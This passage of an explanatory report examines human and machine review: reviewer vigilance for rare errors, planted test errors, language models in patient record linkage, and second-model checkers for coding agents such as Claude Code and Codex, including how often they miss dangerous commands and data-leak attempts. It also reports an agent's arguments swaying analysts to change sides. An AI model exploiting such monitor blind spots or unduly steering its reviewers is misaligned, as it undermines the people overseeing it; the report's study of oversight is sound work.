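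Telling people to concentrate doesn't seem to work. It made no difference in Mackworth's experiments, and according to Scientific American, people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search for rare things. Letting people correct slips is probably more useful. In some laboratory searches, people missed rare targets because they answered too quickly, and they could catch the mistake if they were able to change their last answer. ONS gave its matchers an "undo" button for this reason. An agent could wait a few seconds after the user approves a deletion so the user can still cancel it.

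#### Fewer and better-chosen cases

Sending people fewer cases tires them less and makes habits less likely to form. If the software chooses the cases well, errors also become more common among those people see. Suppose 5 of an agent's 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the software picks out 50 actions that include 4 of the 5. The share of dangerous actions in the queue rises from 0.5% to 8%. If the user would stop 40% of the dangerous actions at the lower share and 80% at the higher one, reviewing the 50 stops about three dangerous actions, while reviewing all 1,000 stops two. The 40% and 80% are invented, but the research on rarity makes this kind of improvement plausible.

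When people review fewer cases, the risk lies in the ones they don't see. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the number of approval prompts. Standing permission reduces fatigue but quietly widens what the agent may do. Automatic approval inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, is safe only if someone has set the sandbox up correctly. Asking only about risky actions is the one approach said to offer both low fatigue and high security, but none of the products in the survey used it. The case for it therefore rests mainly on laboratory research and models.

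#### Known errors planted in the queue

Planting errors makes them less rare and lets the organisation give reviewers feedback, which helped Mackworth's volunteers. In later laboratory searches, people missed fewer rare targets when researchers planted known targets and told people afterwards whether they had found them. But the benefit for each kind of target depended on how often that kind appeared among the planted ones. A company that planted only invoices with misplaced decimal points might do little to help its reviewers notice a changed bank account.

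Planted errors also measure attention directly, unlike approval rates. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 invoices a day and one in 50 contains a planted error. After 20 working days, the reviewer has seen 120 planted errors. If they caught 90, their detection rate is 75%, give or take about eight percentage points. The company could compare mornings with afternoons, or new reviewers with experienced ones, though it would need to combine several reviewers' results to detect a modest difference.

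The company has to remove the planted errors before it pays anybody, and the reviewer spends 2% of the day on cases that don't matter. With agents, the software can display a dangerous command without running it, as the paid testers' prompts did. It would have to tell users right away that the prompt was a test, or they might spend an hour investigating why their agent had tried to delete a database. Users doing their own work may also tolerate far fewer tests than paid reviewers would.

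#### Hiding the machine's answer

Reviewers can't defer to a machine's answer if they can't see it. Having a clerk type an invoice total from the image also solves the problem of reviewers missing errors because they are rare. The clerk isn't searching for errors, and reading the total takes the same attention whether the machine was right or wrong.

A weaker version of this is to show the reviewer the machine's answer only after they have decided. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, the agent's preference made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. An organisation should therefore save the reviewer's first answer and send any conflict to someone else, instead of letting the reviewer quietly change their answer.

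When an agent proposes an action, the software can at least withhold the agent's argument for it. That might help, because most of the analysts later repeated the agent's arguments as their own, but the trial didn't test this. Withholding the argument could also hide facts the reviewer needs, such as which files a command will delete, so the prompt would still have to include them.

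## Can a second model take over part of the review?

A second model can take over much of the routine review, but it catches fewer of the first system's mistakes than its accuracy suggests, because the two tend to be wrong about the same cases. In the simplest design, the first system settles the clear cases and the second model examines the doubtful ones. People then decide the cases the second model can't settle, and check a random sample of those the two systems decided.

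### Language models as clerical reviewers

*Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage*, by Beheshti, Gondara and colleagues, tested language models on data from the Missouri Cancer Registry. Experienced reviewers had labelled 52,917 pairs of patient records, 2,356 of them as matches. The table compares each method's answers with the reviewers' labels.

| Method | False matches | Missed matches | All mistakes |
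|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Ordinary linkage software | | | 17 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, not fine-tuned | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, not fine-tuned | 0 | 839 | 839 |
| Mistral-7B, not fine-tuned | 2,450 | 4 | 2,454 |

The best results depended on fine-tuning with another 58,383 pairs that people had labelled. Six mistakes in 52,917 is a far lower rate than the 1.8% or more on which pairs of reviewers disagreed in the Indiana study, so some of the six may be the reviewers' mistakes. The test shows that a fine-tuned model can reproduce a registry's decisions almost perfectly, but most were easy, since only 2,736 of the pairs had a similarity score between 0.65 and 1.

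Speed is the clearer advantage. On one workstation, Llama-3.3-70B judged those 2,736 pairs in half an hour. At that rate, it would take about 12 hours to judge the 66,637 doubtful pairs in the ONS trial, while the staffing estimate for clerks was 3,500 hours. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took 26 hours to judge the same 2,736 pairs and made about twice as many mistakes. *Leveraging Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage* (2025) calls such models impractical for large-scale linkage.

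Newer models are probably much better at this, but an agency may not be free to use them. *Using artificial intelligence tools to automate manual data processing*, by Alaoui, Avenilla and colleagues, describes the US Census Bureau's attempts to reduce clerical matching with AI. Because of restrictions on its data, the Bureau plans to evaluate only generative models that it can download. It already uses language models to code people's jobs and industries, which spares its clerks about 500,000 cases a year, according to the National Academies' *Federal statistics enters the age of AI carefully*.

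### Combining the two answers

*LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* (2025) proposes a design for national statistical offices that keeps the usual match probabilities and gives only the most uncertain pairs to an open-source language model. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine the model's answer with the pair's existing probability. In the study's experiments, this significantly reduced manual work.

The match weight for the two Margarets from Leeds gave odds of about 7 to 1, or a probability of 87%, that they were the same person. Suppose clerks have checked the language model on similar pairs and found that it answers "match" for 95% of true matches and 10% of non-matches. A "match" answer is then 9.5 times as common among true matches, so it raises the odds to 7 × 9.5, or 66.5 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. This is just above the 98% threshold in the earlier cost example, so the software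 can accept the pair.

If the model answers "non-match", the odds fall. It gives that answer for 5% of true matches and 90% of non-matches, so the software divides the odds by 18. The probability drops to 28%, and a clerk has to decide. Of 1,000 pairs with the same starting odds, the results would be:

| Model's answer | True matches | Non-matches | Chance of a match | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
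| Match | 831 | 13 | 98.5% | accept |
| Non-match | 44 | 112 | 28% | clerk |

The clerks would review 156 pairs instead of 1,000, and 13 false matches would get through.

This treats the model's answer as independent evidence, although the model may be using the same names and dates that produced the match weight. Records in non-matching pairs with a weight this high are unusually alike, so the model is also likely to mistake them for matches. If it answered "match" for 40% of these pairs instead of 10%, the probability after a "match" answer would be 94%, and the pair should go to a clerk. An agency that still used the 10% figure would accept 50 false matches instead of 13. The agency should therefore measure the model's error rate separately for each range of match weights, and could also give the model evidence that the weight leaves out, such as the other members of the household.

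### Showing personal data in stages

Every extra reviewer, human or machine, may see personal data. Two hospitals that want to find their shared patients may not be allowed to show anyone whole records. Rohde, Christen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, have the data owners reveal a little more at each stage:

1. The owners turn each record into a string of ones and zeros. Similar records get similar strings, so an outside organisation can compare them without reading them.
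2. For doubtful pairs, the owners send a separate code for each field, and a statistical model judges which differences matter. Each pair gets its own key. Otherwise, an attacker could guess that the commonest surname code stands for the commonest surname.
3. If the model is still unsure, a person sees a masked version of the pair. Symbols replace fields that are identical or very different, and the person sees only the characters that differ in the rest.

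The second stage helps with cases like these two invented pairs from the paper. Paula Smith and Paul Smith live in the same city and have slightly different birth dates. Peter Cohen appears twice with the same birth date but in different cities. Both pairs get a similarity of 0.82 when software compares whole records, although only the Cohen records refer to the same person.

Rohde and colleagues tested the method on voter records from North Carolina. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.838 to 0.903 after 4,500 reviews by the statistical model, including 200 cases that went on to a person. When the owners sent only fields that partly differed, a measure of how easily someone could identify the people in the masked records fell from above 0.9 to below 0.2.

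The human reviewers were simulated and made random mistakes on 20% of pairs. Real people would probably err on the same confusing pairs, which could do more damage because the statistical model learns from their answers. Masking also hides the household details that helped ONS's clerks. A language model needs readable text, so in this design it could share the work only in the third stage.

### The two-stage checker in Claude Code

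The automatic checker in Claude Code, which stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, reviews some actions twice. A fast filter answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. The checker then reasons about the actions the filter flagged and releases those that seem harmless. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
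|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In a session of 200 harmless actions, the filter alone would interrupt the work 17 times, compared with an average of 0.8 times with both stages. Most of these interruptions affect the agent but not the user.

The second stage reviews only the actions the filter blocks, so it couldn't have lowered the miss rate. It released about 95% of the harmless actions, but also about 11% of the dangerous ones. With only 52 real cases, the final miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

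The extra misses may still be worth accepting if a person has to review the actions that remain flagged. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The filter alone would flag about 860 actions, including nine of the ten. Both stages together would flag about 48, including eight. The reviewer would then find a dangerous action in every six instead of one in every 90, and people miss fewer errors when errors are more common.

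OpenAI uses a second agent in a similar way to review actions by its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and ran without review. The second agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven, and Codex stopped to ask the user about only three. An audit should include approvals like those 713, since the user doesn't see them beforehand. If people checked 300 randomly chosen approvals and found no mistakes, the share of bad approvals would probably be below 1%.

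### Why multiplying two miss rates misleads

Two models can miss the same errors, just as two human reviewers can. If one model misses 10% of errors and the other misses 5%, up to 5% of errors could get past both, rather than the 0.5% found by multiplying the rates.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *r* is the correlation between the misses, then

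share missed by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

| Correlation | Errors missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.26 | 22 |
| 0.36 | 29 |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 50 |

The two middle values come from tests in which 15 open models judged whether statements were true, with probes reading the answers from the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But pairing models from different families hardly changed how often both accepted a false statement. With one kind of probe, the rate was 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family. With another, it was 8.9% and 8.4%. An organisation should therefore care more about the second model's accuracy than about who made it.

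Shared errors also weaken the common rule of calling in a person when two models disagree. In the example, the second model misses 50 errors in 1,000. Disagreement would reveal 45 of them if the two models' misses were unrelated, but only 28 at a correlation of 0.26.

Two models' errors can overlap most where the first model is most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied two cheap models that score essays, chatbot replies and other texts, and could pass doubtful cases to a language model. Language models repeated 96% of one cheap model's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the models' errors were unrelated, about half as many would have been repeated. Some of the repeated errors may not be true errors, because many were on texts that the human raters had disagreed about. Passing doubtful cases to a fast, low-priced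 language model often cut costs by more than half, but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

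There is some evidence that a different model helps find errors in documents and code. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the model that had written the work found 42.7% of them, while one review by that model and one by another found 56.7%. But the two-model pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also couldn't fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

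Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to find some shared errors without human labels. The organisation asks both models to judge a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test can't detect cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so people still need to check some cases where the models agree.

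### How many human ratings are still needed?

A second model can also reduce the number of human checks needed to estimate an average, such as the quality of a chatbot's replies. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a method in which the model rates every reply and people rate a random sample. If the model's ratings of 2,000 replies average 7.4 out of 10, and people rate the sampled replies 0.6 points lower on average than the model does, the corrected estimate is 6.8. The correction works even if the model is consistently too generous.

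The number of human ratings needed is

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) ÷ (*N*/*T* − *R*²)

*N* is the number of items the model rates, and *T* is the number of human ratings that would be enough without a model. *R*² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can predict. If people working alone would have to rate 200 items, the formula gives these figures:

| *R*² | Model rates 400 items | Model rates 2,000 | No limit on model ratings |
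|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 165 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.7 | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 37 | 22 | 20 |

Extra model ratings soon stop helping, because they can't replace the information that only people provide. The organisation also has to estimate *R*² from a pilot. If it plans for an *R*² of 0.7 and collects 65 human ratings, but the true value is 0.5, its result will be only as precise as an estimate from about 126 human ratings alone. The method assumes that the human ratings are correct.

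People can rate more of the kinds of items that the model rates less accurately. In one of Kim's examples, the model rates 500 items of each of two kinds, with an *R*² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The plan with the fewest human ratings uses 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both kinds equally would take about 101, only about seven more.

When errors are rare, *R*² can be low even if the model is good at finding them. Suppose 0.26% of 100,000 invoice totals are wrong, as estimated in the audit plan, and a second model flags 80% of the wrong totals and 0.5% of the right ones. *R*² is then only about 0.23. To estimate the error rate with a coefficient of variation of 0.2, people would have to check about 9,600 invoices without the model and about 7,500 with Kim's basic method.

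The company would avoid many more human checks by sampling flagged and unflagged invoices separately, using Neyman allocation. It would need only about 2,500 checks, including around 310 of the 700 flagged invoices. But reviewers would expect to find only about one error among the 2,200 unflagged invoices they checked. The estimate of errors that both models missed would be as uncertain as ONS's estimate from a single false match, so the company would be wise to check more unflagged invoices.
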